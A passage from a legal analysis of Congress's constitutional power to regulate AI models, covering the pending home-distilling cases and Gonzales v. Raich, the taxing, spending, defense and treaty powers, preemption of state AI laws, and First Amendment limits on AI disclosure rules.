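This objection is strong against laws on remote risks but weak against laws on attacks that would very probably have succeeded. The federal statute on weapons of mass destruction suggests how to separate the two. It covers biological weapons as well as bombs, and prosecutors used it against Timothy McVeigh for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Prosecutors can satisfy its commerce requirement by proving that the results of the offense affected interstate or foreign commerce or, for an attempt or conspiracy, would have done so. If they take this route, they must show what the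 defendant's own plan would have done, and cannot rely on the average danger of similar plans.

An AI crime statute could use the same words and add a minimum level of harm, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage in Obernolte and Trahan's definition of catastrophic risk. A person who used a model to plan a plausible attack with a virus would have little chance of winning a *Morrison* challenge to such a law, though no court has held that a single non-economic event can satisfy the substantial effects test.

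The argument gives much weaker support to a law that forbids research because it might one day lead to a disaster. A ban on creating systems that "could lead to" superintelligence prohibits an act many steps away from the feared loss, and experts disagree widely about how likely that loss is. If the conduct is not economic and the ban is not part of a scheme to regulate a market, judges decide for themselves whether its effect on commerce is substantial. The government would have to persuade them by estimating how likely an event is that has never happened.

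## What would change if the Supreme Court narrowed Raich?

Congress could probably ban dangerous models kept at home if it also licensed the companies that sell them, but that prediction depends on *Gonzales v. Raich*. In 2026 an Ohio man who wants to make whiskey in his house asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*. In October the Court agreed to hear a different case about the ban on making whiskey at home, in which the government had raised only a question about taxes.

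### Two home distillers

Americans may brew beer and make wine at home, but federal law makes it a crime to distill spirits there. The ban, which dates from the 1860s and is part of the tax code, also covers any shed, yard or enclosure connected with a dwelling house. A violator faces up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

John Ream is a former aerospace engineer who opened a brewpub in Newark, Ohio. He wants to make bourbon and rye for himself and his wife, and he picked out a five-gallon copper still that costs about $600. With a mash of 10 percent alcohol, each run would make at most six bottles, and the full federal tax on them would be $13.50. He says he would register and pay. He did not want to risk prosecution, so he sued in January 2024 without buying the still.

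Scott McNutt, of New Jersey, held a federal permit to make fuel alcohol in a shed 261 feet from his house, according to *Can You Make Whiskey At Home?* (Erb 2026). He wanted to try making spirits to drink and perhaps start a business one day. In 2014 the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau warned him that he could face criminal penalties. He and the Hobby Distillers Association sued in Texas.

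Both men's cases reached federal appeals courts, which had to decide whether the ban was a necessary and proper way to collect the tax on spirits. On April 10, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled unanimously for McNutt in an opinion by Judge Edith Jones, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for limited government. The court reasoned that the ban reduces revenue because it stops people from making what Congress taxes. It also found no limit to the government's theory, since almost anything people do at home might hide something taxable.

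Eleven days later the Sixth Circuit ruled against Ream. Judge Raymond Kethledge relied on the history of the tax. A House committee had estimated in 1867 that at least seven-eighths of the spirits made in the country escaped the tax, and a still is easier to hide in a house than in a registered distillery. He said his reasoning would not let Congress tax bread and then forbid home baking, because Congress has no comparable history of trying and failing to collect a tax on bread.

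### The question the Court accepted

The Buckeye Institute, the Ohio think tank that represents Ream, asked the Supreme Court in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether the ban exceeds all of Congress's listed powers. It also asked the Court to overrule *Raich*, or at least to make clear that the commerce power does not cover local, noncommercial conduct and that judges must apply "meaningful judicial scrutiny" when Congress uses that power.

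The government's own petition in McNutt's case asked only about the taxing power. The Court granted it on October 19, 2026, and the docket in *Department of Justice, et al., Petitioner v. Scott McNutt, et al* (Supreme Court, 2026) shows no additional question. *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* (Kunzelman, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had urged the Court to avoid the commerce question. The department also asked the justices to hold Ream's petition until they decide McNutt's case. The docket for Ream (Supreme Court, 2026) runs to the conference of October 16 and shows neither a grant nor a denial.

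The government defended the ban on home distilling under *Raich* in both trial courts, arguing that home distilling affects the liquor market as home-grown marijuana affects the drug market. In Texas, Judge Mark Pittman ruled against it in 2024 partly on Commerce Clause grounds, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The government dropped the theory when it appealed that ruling, but revived it in Ream's appeal after the Sixth Circuit ordered it to brief the merits. In its August 2026 *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the government was "no longer advancing" the theory, and it did not defend *Raich*.

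Ream's lawyers replied that this was a tactic to protect *Raich* from review. In the Buckeye Institute's *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, they pointed out that the government had neither admitted an error nor promised not to use the theory again. They are right about that, but the Court can still decide McNutt's case without mentioning the commerce power. It can uphold the ban under the taxing power, or strike it down if that argument fails, because the government has offered no other defense. Under its own rules, the Court considers only the questions in the petition it granted and any that those questions fairly include. In *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, Ilya Somin (2026), a law professor at George Mason University, welcomed the Fifth Circuit's decision but thought it less significant because the court had not considered the Commerce Clause.

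*Raich* could still lose some of its force in McNutt's case. The government's tax argument relies on the Necessary and Proper Clause, as Stevens and Scalia did when they upheld the marijuana ban. In *United States v. Comstock* (2010), the Court let the federal government hold sexually dangerous, mentally ill prisoners after their sentences ended, and it cited *Raich* on how closely a law must fit the power it serves. The Department of Justice now cites *Comstock* to argue that a ban need only be "rationally related" to collecting the tax. If the justices require a closer fit, defendants in gun and drug cases will say that the comprehensive scheme argument needs one too. Lower courts would then have to decide how much of the deference in *Raich* remains.

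The commerce question could also come back through Ream. If the government loses McNutt's case, the Court would probably set aside the Sixth Circuit's ruling in Ream's case and send the case back. The government could then revive its commerce theory, and the Sixth Circuit would have to apply *Raich* as it stands. Ream would need another petition to challenge it. McNutt's lawyers have until January 13, 2027, to file their brief, so the Court will probably decide his case by early July 2027. A decision on Ream's second question would come much later, if at all.

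### The case for narrowing it

Ream's lawyers object to the dictionary definition of "economic" in *Raich* for much the same reason O'Connor did in her dissent. They want the word to exclude noncommercial conduct, so in practice an activity would count as economic only when someone does it for gain. Neither Ream's whiskey nor Monson's marijuana would count. Filburn might still lose, because he sold part of his crop and ran a farm for a living.

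Randy Barnett, a Georgetown law professor, argued the case for Raich and Monson before the Supreme Court in 2004. *Brief of Professor Randy E. Barnett as Amicus Curiae* (Barnett, 2026) supports Ream, whose lawyers cite it to argue that *Raich* conflicts with the Constitution's original meaning and the Court's other decisions. In a 2001 article, Barnett reviewed uses of "commerce" in the records of the Constitutional Convention, the state ratification debates and the *Federalist* papers, and concluded that it meant trade and transport, not farming or manufacturing. In 2003 he argued that the founders took "necessary" to mean more than convenient. On that reading, a judge has to check whether a law really helps carry out a listed power.

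In a 2006 article, Somin objected to the combined effect of three parts of *Raich*. Its broad definition of "economic" covers most conduct, its regulatory scheme argument covers much of the rest, and under rational basis review the government does not have to prove that either applies in fact. Each part would widen federal power on its own, and together they leave few federal laws at risk.

To defend the ban on home distilling, the Department of Justice quotes an 1866 Treasury report on "great numbers" of small stills hidden in garrets and cellars. The Buckeye Institute replies that Congress's own 280-page investigation blamed large commercial distillers, who found it cheaper to bribe officials than to pay a tax of two dollars a gallon, which was more than spirits sold for. Two tax inspectors told the investigators that they had never found an illegal still in a house. Under rational basis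 review, a judge doesn't need to decide which account is more accurate, because a reasonable legislator could have believed the Treasury. A judge who had to decide whether the ban was necessary would need to weigh the evidence.

Justice Thomas, who dissented in *Raich*, has more recently argued that later federal policy has undermined the decision's reasoning. Since late 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, while keeping the drug illegal. In 2021, when the Court declined to hear a Colorado marijuana dispensary's tax dispute, Thomas called this a "half-in, half-out regime" and suggested that a ban on growing marijuana locally might no longer be necessary to support it. The same reasoning applies to AI. If Congress required licenses only from large AI developers and left most model sharing alone, but imprisoned hobbyists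 for keeping certain models, a hobbyist could argue that a scheme with so many deliberate exceptions can work without prosecuting her.

The State of Ohio (2026) and 14 other states also filed a brief supporting Ream, and his lawyers cite it to argue that *Raich* invades powers reserved to the states. Many states would gain little in practice from a narrower rule. They could permit home distilling under their own law, but most already had the power to ban whatever the federal government could not.

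### The case for keeping it

Courts have often relied on *Raich* since 2005. The Ninth Circuit used it to uphold the machine gun ban, the Eleventh Circuit used it to uphold the ban on possessing child sexual abuse images, and the Supreme Court used it to uphold a conviction in the case of a Virginia gang that robbed drug dealers. Ream's lawyers say that later decisions have "quietly confined" *Raich*. The health insurance decision supports that claim, since Roberts described *Raich* there as a case about a scheme that local exceptions would have undercut. But the robbery decision does not support it, because seven justices relied on *Raich* there to extend federal power to a violent crime.

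The drug laws are the largest reliance interest, but how much they would be disrupted depends on which part of Raich the Court narrowed. If the Court defined "economic" to require a profit motive, nearly every federal drug prosecution would survive, because dealers sell drugs for money. The change would help people who grow or make drugs for their own use, though even they could still lose under the scheme argument. Closer review of necessity would disrupt enforcement more. Prosecutors would have to defend the lack of a personal-use exception, and if a court ordered one, they would have to prove that a person growing plants in a basement meant to sell them. Justice Stevens raised that concern in his 2005 opinion for the Court.

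The Court's earlier attempts to limit the commerce power are the best argument against trying again. In 1918 it struck down a federal ban on shipping goods between states from factories that employed young children, because it regarded factory work as a local matter. In 1936 it struck down federal labor rules for coal mines for much the same reason. It abandoned this approach the following year and overruled the child labor decision in 1941. Thomas's reading of "commerce" would revive the distinction between making goods and trading them, on which both rulings depended. In his *Lopez* opinion he acknowledged that many people thought it too late to reopen the question, and that reliance on existing law might keep the Court from starting over.

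A rule based on gain would be less disruptive, but it would create its own hard cases. McNutt wanted to distill for pleasure and thought he might open a business someday. An AI company may publish a model for free to win customers for its other services. A hobbyist may post one in the hope that an employer notices. Judges would have to decide whose purpose counts and how distant the gain may be, and they would disagree. Still, *Lopez* and *Morrison* already require judges to separate economic from non-economic conduct. A narrower definition of economic conduct would move that line, but it probably wouldn't be harder to apply than the present one.

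The justices have shown few signs of being eager to narrow *Raich*. Canna Provisions and other Massachusetts marijuana businesses argued that Congress had given up on eliminating the interstate marijuana market and that *Raich* had lost its basis. The First Circuit rejected the argument in May 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. Over the following twelve months the Court also declined the challenges to the Corporate Transparency Act and Brown's challenge to the kidnapping law. Justices decline cases for many reasons, but it takes only four votes to hear one, and four justices who wanted to reconsider *Raich* quickly had several chances. The 2005 votes in *Raich* are little help in predicting how the Court would rule, because every justice who decided the case except Thomas had left the Court by the end of 2022.

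### Four rules and five acts

The Court could leave *Raich* alone, or it could change the law in one of three ways that would affect AI statutes differently.

Closer review of necessity would weaken the scheme argument. Justice Kennedy described a similar standard when concurring in the judgment in *Comstock*, writing that the commerce cases require "a demonstrated link in fact" between the law and the power behind it. Congress could still ban local conduct to protect a market regulation, but the government would need evidence that exempting that conduct would do real harm.

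Defining economic activity as conduct for gain would weaken the argument from production and consumption, but it would not by itself weaken the scheme argument, which is why Ream asked the Court for both changes. Under that definition, a person who fine-tunes a model for her own use would no longer be engaged in economic activity, but Congress could still reach her through a licensing statute if judges kept deferring to its view of what the statute needs.

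Justice Thomas's originalist reading would go much further. It would end the substantial effects test and let Congress regulate local conduct only as a direct and necessary means of regulating interstate trade.

The table applies each rule to five acts. It assumes that a single federal statute requires developers who sell models to get a license, contains the ban or duty in each row, and does not require proof of a link to interstate commerce. Every entry is an inference, because no court has applied any of these rules to AI.

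| Act | *Raich* kept | Closer review of necessity | "Economic" means for gain | Thomas's original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model for sale | Valid: it is production for a national market | Valid: the effect on the market is easy to prove | Valid: the developer trains the model to make money | Uncertain: making a product is not trade, so the rule must directly serve a rule on interstate sales |
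| Training a model only for the company's own use | Probably valid: the model replaces things the company would buy | Probably valid, if the government has evidence of that effect | Probably valid for a business, doubtful for a university | Vulnerable: nobody buys or sells the model |
| Publishing open weights | Valid: it is distribution of a product that competes nationally | Valid: a published model visibly competes with paid ones | Valid for a company that gains customers, doubtful for a hobbyist | Uncertain: a gift is not clearly trade, even across state lines |
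| Keeping a model at home | Probably valid as part of the licensing scheme | Vulnerable without proof that home copies undercut licensing | Probably valid through the scheme | Probably invalid |
| Reporting incidents, for developers | Valid: it is a duty on a business | Valid: regulators plainly need the information | Valid for developers that operate for profit | Probably valid for models sold across state lines, uncertain for others |

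Most current proposals that apply to companies would survive any narrowing of Raich short of Thomas's view. The Great American AI Act covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Nearly all of them train models for gain, and the government could prove the size of their market from their own financial records. The main exception would be a university that trained a model above the threshold and never released it. Under the narrower definition, the university would have a reasonable as-applied challenge to the draft.

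Home possession is the act most exposed to closer review. The facts would often be bad for the government, because exempting a home copy of weights that are already public creates no new gap in the regulation. Under *Raich*, the government could answer that a legislator might reasonably have thought otherwise. Under closer review, it would have to produce evidence, for example that people had restored abilities that licensed developers removed, that others then copied the altered models, and that developers lost customers or could not contain the abilities. It may be able to show this for some models. For a hobbyist who never shares anything, it would have to rely on what other people in her position do, and a skeptical judge could ask how many of their models actually reach anyone else.

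A ban on a research method would be nearly as vulnerable to challenge, even inside a licensing statute. Small experiments would fall outside the narrower definition of economic activity, and under closer review the government would need evidence that exempting them would defeat the rules on large laboratories. Congress could most easily avoid that argument by applying the ban only above a minimum amount of compute.

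If the Court adopted Thomas's approach, Congress would have to rewrite AI law to regulate mainly sales. It could ban interstate sales of access to models their developers had not tested, and could probably require the records needed to enforce that ban. Duties on training would need a direct connection to those sales. Thomas accepted in *Raich* that a general ban on local marijuana might be a suitable way to stop the interstate trade, so he might accept a rule that developers test a model during training if they intend to sell it. A rule for models that a company never sells would be much harder to defend. The internet element that protects a possession ban under current law would also be less reliable, given Thomas's objections in *Alderman*.

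Congress can prepare for closer review with little effort. It could hold hearings on how often home users share modified models and how that affects licensed developers, and put its findings in the statute. Unlike the findings in *Morrison*, these would not depend on a long chain of cause and effect, and they are the kind of evidence O'Connor said was missing in *Raich*. Congress could also put the possession ban in a separate section, with a clause preserving the rest of the statute, so that a home user's successful challenge to the ban would leave the rules on developers in force.

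## What other powers could Congress use, and what other limits apply?

Even under *Raich*, a standalone ban on possessing a dangerous model might not bind a hobbyist who alters one at home, and a ban on harming people with AI would probably not cover someone who uses it to poison a neighbor. Congress could also try its powers to tax, spend, provide for defense, regulate trade with other countries and pass laws to carry out treaties. A statute needs only one valid source of power, so government lawyers usually argue for several.

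Congress faced a similar problem in the early 1950s, when it was deciding whether to let private companies handle nuclear materials. Estep's *Federal Control of Health and Safety Standards in Peacetime Private Atomic Energy* (1954) examines five powers that might support federal safety rules for those companies. When he wrote, the Supreme Court had not struck down a federal law for lack of congressional power in seventeen years, so his confidence about the commerce power is out of date. Much of his analysis of the other powers still holds.

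### Foreign commerce

The Commerce Clause also gives Congress power over commerce with foreign nations, which the Supreme Court has treated as stronger than its power over commerce among the states. In a 1979 case about a California tax on Japanese shipping containers, the Court saw evidence that the founders had intended this. A federal rule at the border takes little power from the states, so the main concern in *Lopez* hardly arises. In 1904 the Court upheld a federal ban on importing low-quality tea and held that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries. A law that actually regulates imports or exports will almost always survive a challenge to Congress's power.

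Federal officials have already applied this power to AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models. The department dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Congress could put such a rule in a statute. It could also bar people from downloading weights from foreign servers, or allow AI chip imports only if the importers' customers register large training runs.

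A condition on chips would have to keep applying after they entered the country. Estep cites a 1948 decision in which the Court applied federal drug-labeling law to a retail sale six months after the tablets had arrived in the state, properly labeled. That decision helps the government. But the further from the border a rule applies, the more it resembles the theory Justice Thomas attacked in *Alderman*, under which anything that ever crossed a state line remains under federal control. A hobbyist who alters a model already on her disk isn't importing anything, and the Court has not explained how the *Lopez* categories apply to foreign commerce.

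### Taxing

Congress may tax conduct that it could not regulate directly. In the 2012 health insurance case, Roberts and four other justices upheld the payment for going uninsured as a tax for three reasons. For most people it was far less than the price of insurance, so they could reasonably choose to pay it instead. People owed it whether or not they had knowingly done anything wrong. The Internal Revenue Service collected it but could not prosecute those who refused to pay.

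Estep contrasted it with a child labor tax that the Court struck down in 1922. An employer who knowingly hired one child owed 10 percent of a year's profits, the same as an employer who hired 500, and the Labor Department helped with enforcement. He thought Congress could avoid these faults by dropping the knowledge requirement, leaving the tax to the Treasury and taxing each transaction.

The closest model for AI is the National Firearms Act of 1934. It put a $200 tax, nearly $5,000 in today's money, on each transfer of a machine gun or sawed-off shotgun, and the Court upheld its tax on dealers in 1937. Congress could similarly tax anyone who gives a model a listed dangerous ability, including the hobbyist who never sells or shares anything, and charge less if a federal laboratory has tested the model. Estep suggested taxing handlers of radioactive material at two rates, citing a 1904 decision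 that upheld a tax of ten cents a pound on margarine colored to look like butter and a quarter of a cent on uncolored margarine.

Congress would have to tax making or transferring the model rather than owning it, because a tax on owning personal property is probably a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, which is hardly practical. In 1968 the Court held that gamblers could refuse to register for a federal gambling tax if registering would expose them to prosecution, partly overruling a 1953 case on which Estep had relied. A hobbyist in a state that outlawed her model could refuse to register it on the same ground. The tax must also be a real one. Congress cut the firearms tax to zero for silencers and some other weapons starting in January 2026, and gun owners sued, arguing that a registry without a tax has no constitutional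 basis.

Congress can also use some criminal penalties to support a tax. The firearms law makes keeping an unregistered weapon a crime punishable by prison, and lower courts have upheld this as a way to protect the tax. The home-distilling case concerns how much further Congress may go.

### Spending

Estep called the spending power the "power to buy compliance rather than demand it". In the leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The spending must serve the general welfare, and its conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the funding, not require anything unconstitutional and leave the recipient a real choice. The highway money was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget. In the health insurance case, Congress threatened to withhold all of a state's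 Medicaid funding, which was over 10 percent of a typical state budget, and seven justices found that coercive.

The spending power suits the university that trains a large model on research grants and never releases it, the case where the commerce power looked doubtful. Congress could require testing and registration as a condition of the grants. It could also pay states to train detectives for cases like the Toledo poisoning, and leave the prosecution to Ohio. It could not use this power to regulate a hobbyist who takes no federal money.

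Congress has similar control over federal property. Estep cited decisions from 1840 onward in which the Court let the government attach conditions when it leased or sold lead mines, land and hydroelectric power. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes using this power to require data centers on federal land to run on renewable energy and report monthly. Safety conditions on the models trained there would rest on the same power.

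### Defense

The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies and maintain a navy, and the Necessary and Proper Clause lets it pass laws to carry out those powers. Courts defer heavily to Congress in wartime, but it is less certain that these powers support peacetime rules for private industry. Estep argued that a nuclear war would require workers who knew how to handle radioactive material and had not already absorbed the maximum safe dose, so Congress could limit exposure in private plants beforehand. He admitted that practically no case came close to addressing the question. His best precedent was a 1948 decision that upheld rent control three years after the fighting stopped, because the war had caused the housing shortage. In that decision, the Court warned that a looser rule could "swallow up all other powers of Congress".

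In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on that use of the Act. The defense power supports this reporting duty fairly well, since the armed forces clearly need to know what the strongest models can do. It is a weak basis for punishing a hobbyist, because almost anything dangerous might matter in a war, and accepting that reasoning would leave the power with almost no limit.

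### Treaties

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) is the precedent that reads Congress's power most generously. Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, so was the statute, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty.

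No treaty in force requires the United States to license or ban frontier models. If a president agreed with China that both countries would outlaw private possession of certain models, and two thirds of the Senate consented, Congress could enforce the ban under *Holland*, including in private homes, even if the Supreme Court narrowed or overruled *Raich*.

Three justices questioned that reasoning in *Bond*, the chemical weapons case. Scalia argued that the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress help the president make treaties, but that a treaty already made gives Congress no new power. Thomas would have limited treaties to dealings between nations, excluding purely domestic matters. Alito thought a treaty must address a matter of legitimate international concern, which includes real chemical weapons but not a local poisoning, even if a treaty called for making it a federal crime. The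 majority did not reach the question, so *Holland* still binds lower courts. An agreement about AI models that could help build weapons would probably satisfy Alito's test.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Federal control of nuclear material is the nearest precedent for regulating a dangerous technology at its source. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress made defense and security its "paramount objective" and kept the field a virtual government monopoly. Congress opened the field to private industry with a new Act in 1954.

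In findings now codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, Congress said that atomic energy was vital to the common defense and that processing and using nuclear material affected interstate and foreign commerce. Because an accident might cause damage across state lines, the Atomic Energy Act treats the operation of nuclear facilities as being in interstate commerce. Congress also cited the general welfare to justify its spending, and said that one purpose of controlling private possession was to ensure the government could keep its agreements with other nations. Two other findings relied on government ownership of property and nuclear material. Congress repealed them in 1964, when it allowed private companies to own the material, and declared that the change did not reduce federal authority to regulate it.

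In its main decisions about the Act, the Supreme Court has assumed that Congress had the power to pass it. In 1978 the Court upheld a limit on the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and in 1983 it let California refuse new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of the waste. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine uranium in Virginia argued unsuccessfully that the Act overrode the state's ban on mining it. The Court decided none of these cases on whether Congress could regulate nuclear material, so the Act is an example of a power that courts have long accepted without ruling on it.

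An AI statute could copy the Atomic Energy Act's findings, but they would carry less weight. Radiation can cross state lines on its own, while harm from a model usually depends on how someone uses it. The government also initially owned nearly all the fissile material, so it could attach conditions to every loan or sale. Private companies built the frontier models without needing federal material.

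### Data centers

For large models, the closest equivalent of a reactor is the data center. A Congressional Research Service report on federal power over data centers, published on September 3, 2026, identifies the commerce, taxing and spending powers as Congress's main options, according to a summary by the news site Legis1. Congress could directly regulate the design, location, construction and operation of data centers because they perform vital functions in the internet, which lower courts widely treat as a channel and an instrumentality of interstate commerce. No court has ruled on whether data centers belong in those categories.

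The bills Legis1 describes use all three powers. Some would tax the electricity that data centers consume or attach conditions to energy grants. Others, such as the moratorium bill Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 (*S. 4214*), would bar new construction.

Davidson (2026), in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*, reported that analysts regard the extent of federal authority over data centers as untested. They expect the dispute to be mostly about who sets electricity rates, which states have long set for local customers. Congress's power over the buildings is easier to defend, since they are costly commercial projects even if a court refused to call them instrumentalities of interstate commerce. Rules for data centers would therefore cover nearly every frontier training run without needing aggregation, but they would not apply to a model on a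 home computer.

### Displacing state AI laws

Many of the companies that want a federal AI law want it mainly to override state laws. Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law, but only if Congress had the power to pass it.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), which concerned a 1992 federal statute that made it unlawful for states to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" betting on sports. New Jersey wanted to allow it. Justice Alito wrote that a preemption law must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private parties. The betting law failed because it told state legislatures what laws they could have. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* quotes the Court as saying there was "no way" to understand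 the provision as regulating private actors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* likewise explains that Congress displaces state law by regulating private actors directly and may not issue commands to state governments.

The Court considers a law's effect as well as its wording when deciding which kind of law Congress has passed. The federal statute that deregulated airlines forbids states to enact certain laws, but the Court in *Murphy* accepted it because its effect was to give airlines a right to set their own fares and routes. The bar on state laws in the Great American AI Act would be easier to defend if Congress wrote it as a right of developers to follow only the federal rules. The House took a riskier course in 2025 by passing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws without any federal rules to replace them. The Senate recast the ban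 as a condition on broadband money and then removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Congress may still ask states to consider a policy. According to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers absorb the cost of their electricity. The regulators would remain free to decide against it.

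To override state rules on training, Congress has to claim the same power over training that would support strict federal rules. If possessing a model at home were beyond the commerce power, Congress could not use that power to override a state law against it.

### The First Amendment

A law can be well within the commerce power and still violate the First Amendment. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* that *Wickard* leaves AI companies almost no protection from economic regulation, but that nearly all regulation of language models is unconstitutional because they produce words. He nonetheless bet that the Supreme Court would side with the government. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes the legal case in more detail, relying on the public's right to receive information and on a developer's right to editorial control over its training data and guardrails. He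 is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation.

The best reply is that most frontier bills regulate what companies do. Testing a model, securing its weights and keeping the means to shut it down are conduct, even if the product generates text. A commenter on Caplan's post made this point, and it seems right. It does not apply to duties to publish, because a law that makes a company disclose information compels speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. They think such laws can survive, especially if they require facts about a product and not judgments on contested questions.

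xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, but cautioned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The Ninth Circuit had earlier blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced those risks. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would require developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which is uncomfortably similar. Requiring developers to report that someone stole a model's weights on a certain date should be safer, because that is a statement of fact.

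A home user who lost on the commerce power could also invoke *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films in his house. Barthold concedes that the decision rests partly on privacy in the home. That protection has limits, since in 1990 the Court allowed states to punish people for keeping child sexual abuse images at home.

### Which limit would decide a real case?

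Of the other limits, the First Amendment is the most likely to decide a court challenge. It applies to the publication duties in the bills closest to the political center, and the companies that would have to publish can afford to sue. One already has. Congress can't fix a First Amendment problem by adding a link to interstate commerce. Bans on releasing open weights would also raise First Amendment questions, and the law on those is less settled.

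States would probably challenge any broad federal preemption of their AI laws as soon as it took effect. Courts would more often have to decide which state laws are preempted than whether Congress commanded the states, because Congress can fairly easily draft a statute that complies with *Murphy*. But a bare moratorium like the House's could be struck down under *Murphy*.

The *Lopez* and *Morrison* limit ranks below both. It threatens bans on home possession, research methods and local violence, and only if Congress doesn't tie the ban to use of the internet or some other link to commerce. Congress has not passed such a ban. Prosecutors could also avoid most test cases by charging defendants who sold something.

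The limits on the other powers matter least, because Congress would probably use those powers to support a law that already rests on commerce. The coercion rule for spending could decide a case if Congress threatened to withhold a large share of states' federal funding because of their AI laws. A court could strike down a tax if Congress set it so high that it worked as a punishment. The doubts about *Missouri v. Holland* would matter only after the United States had ratified an AI treaty and prosecuted someone whom Congress could not reach under any other power.
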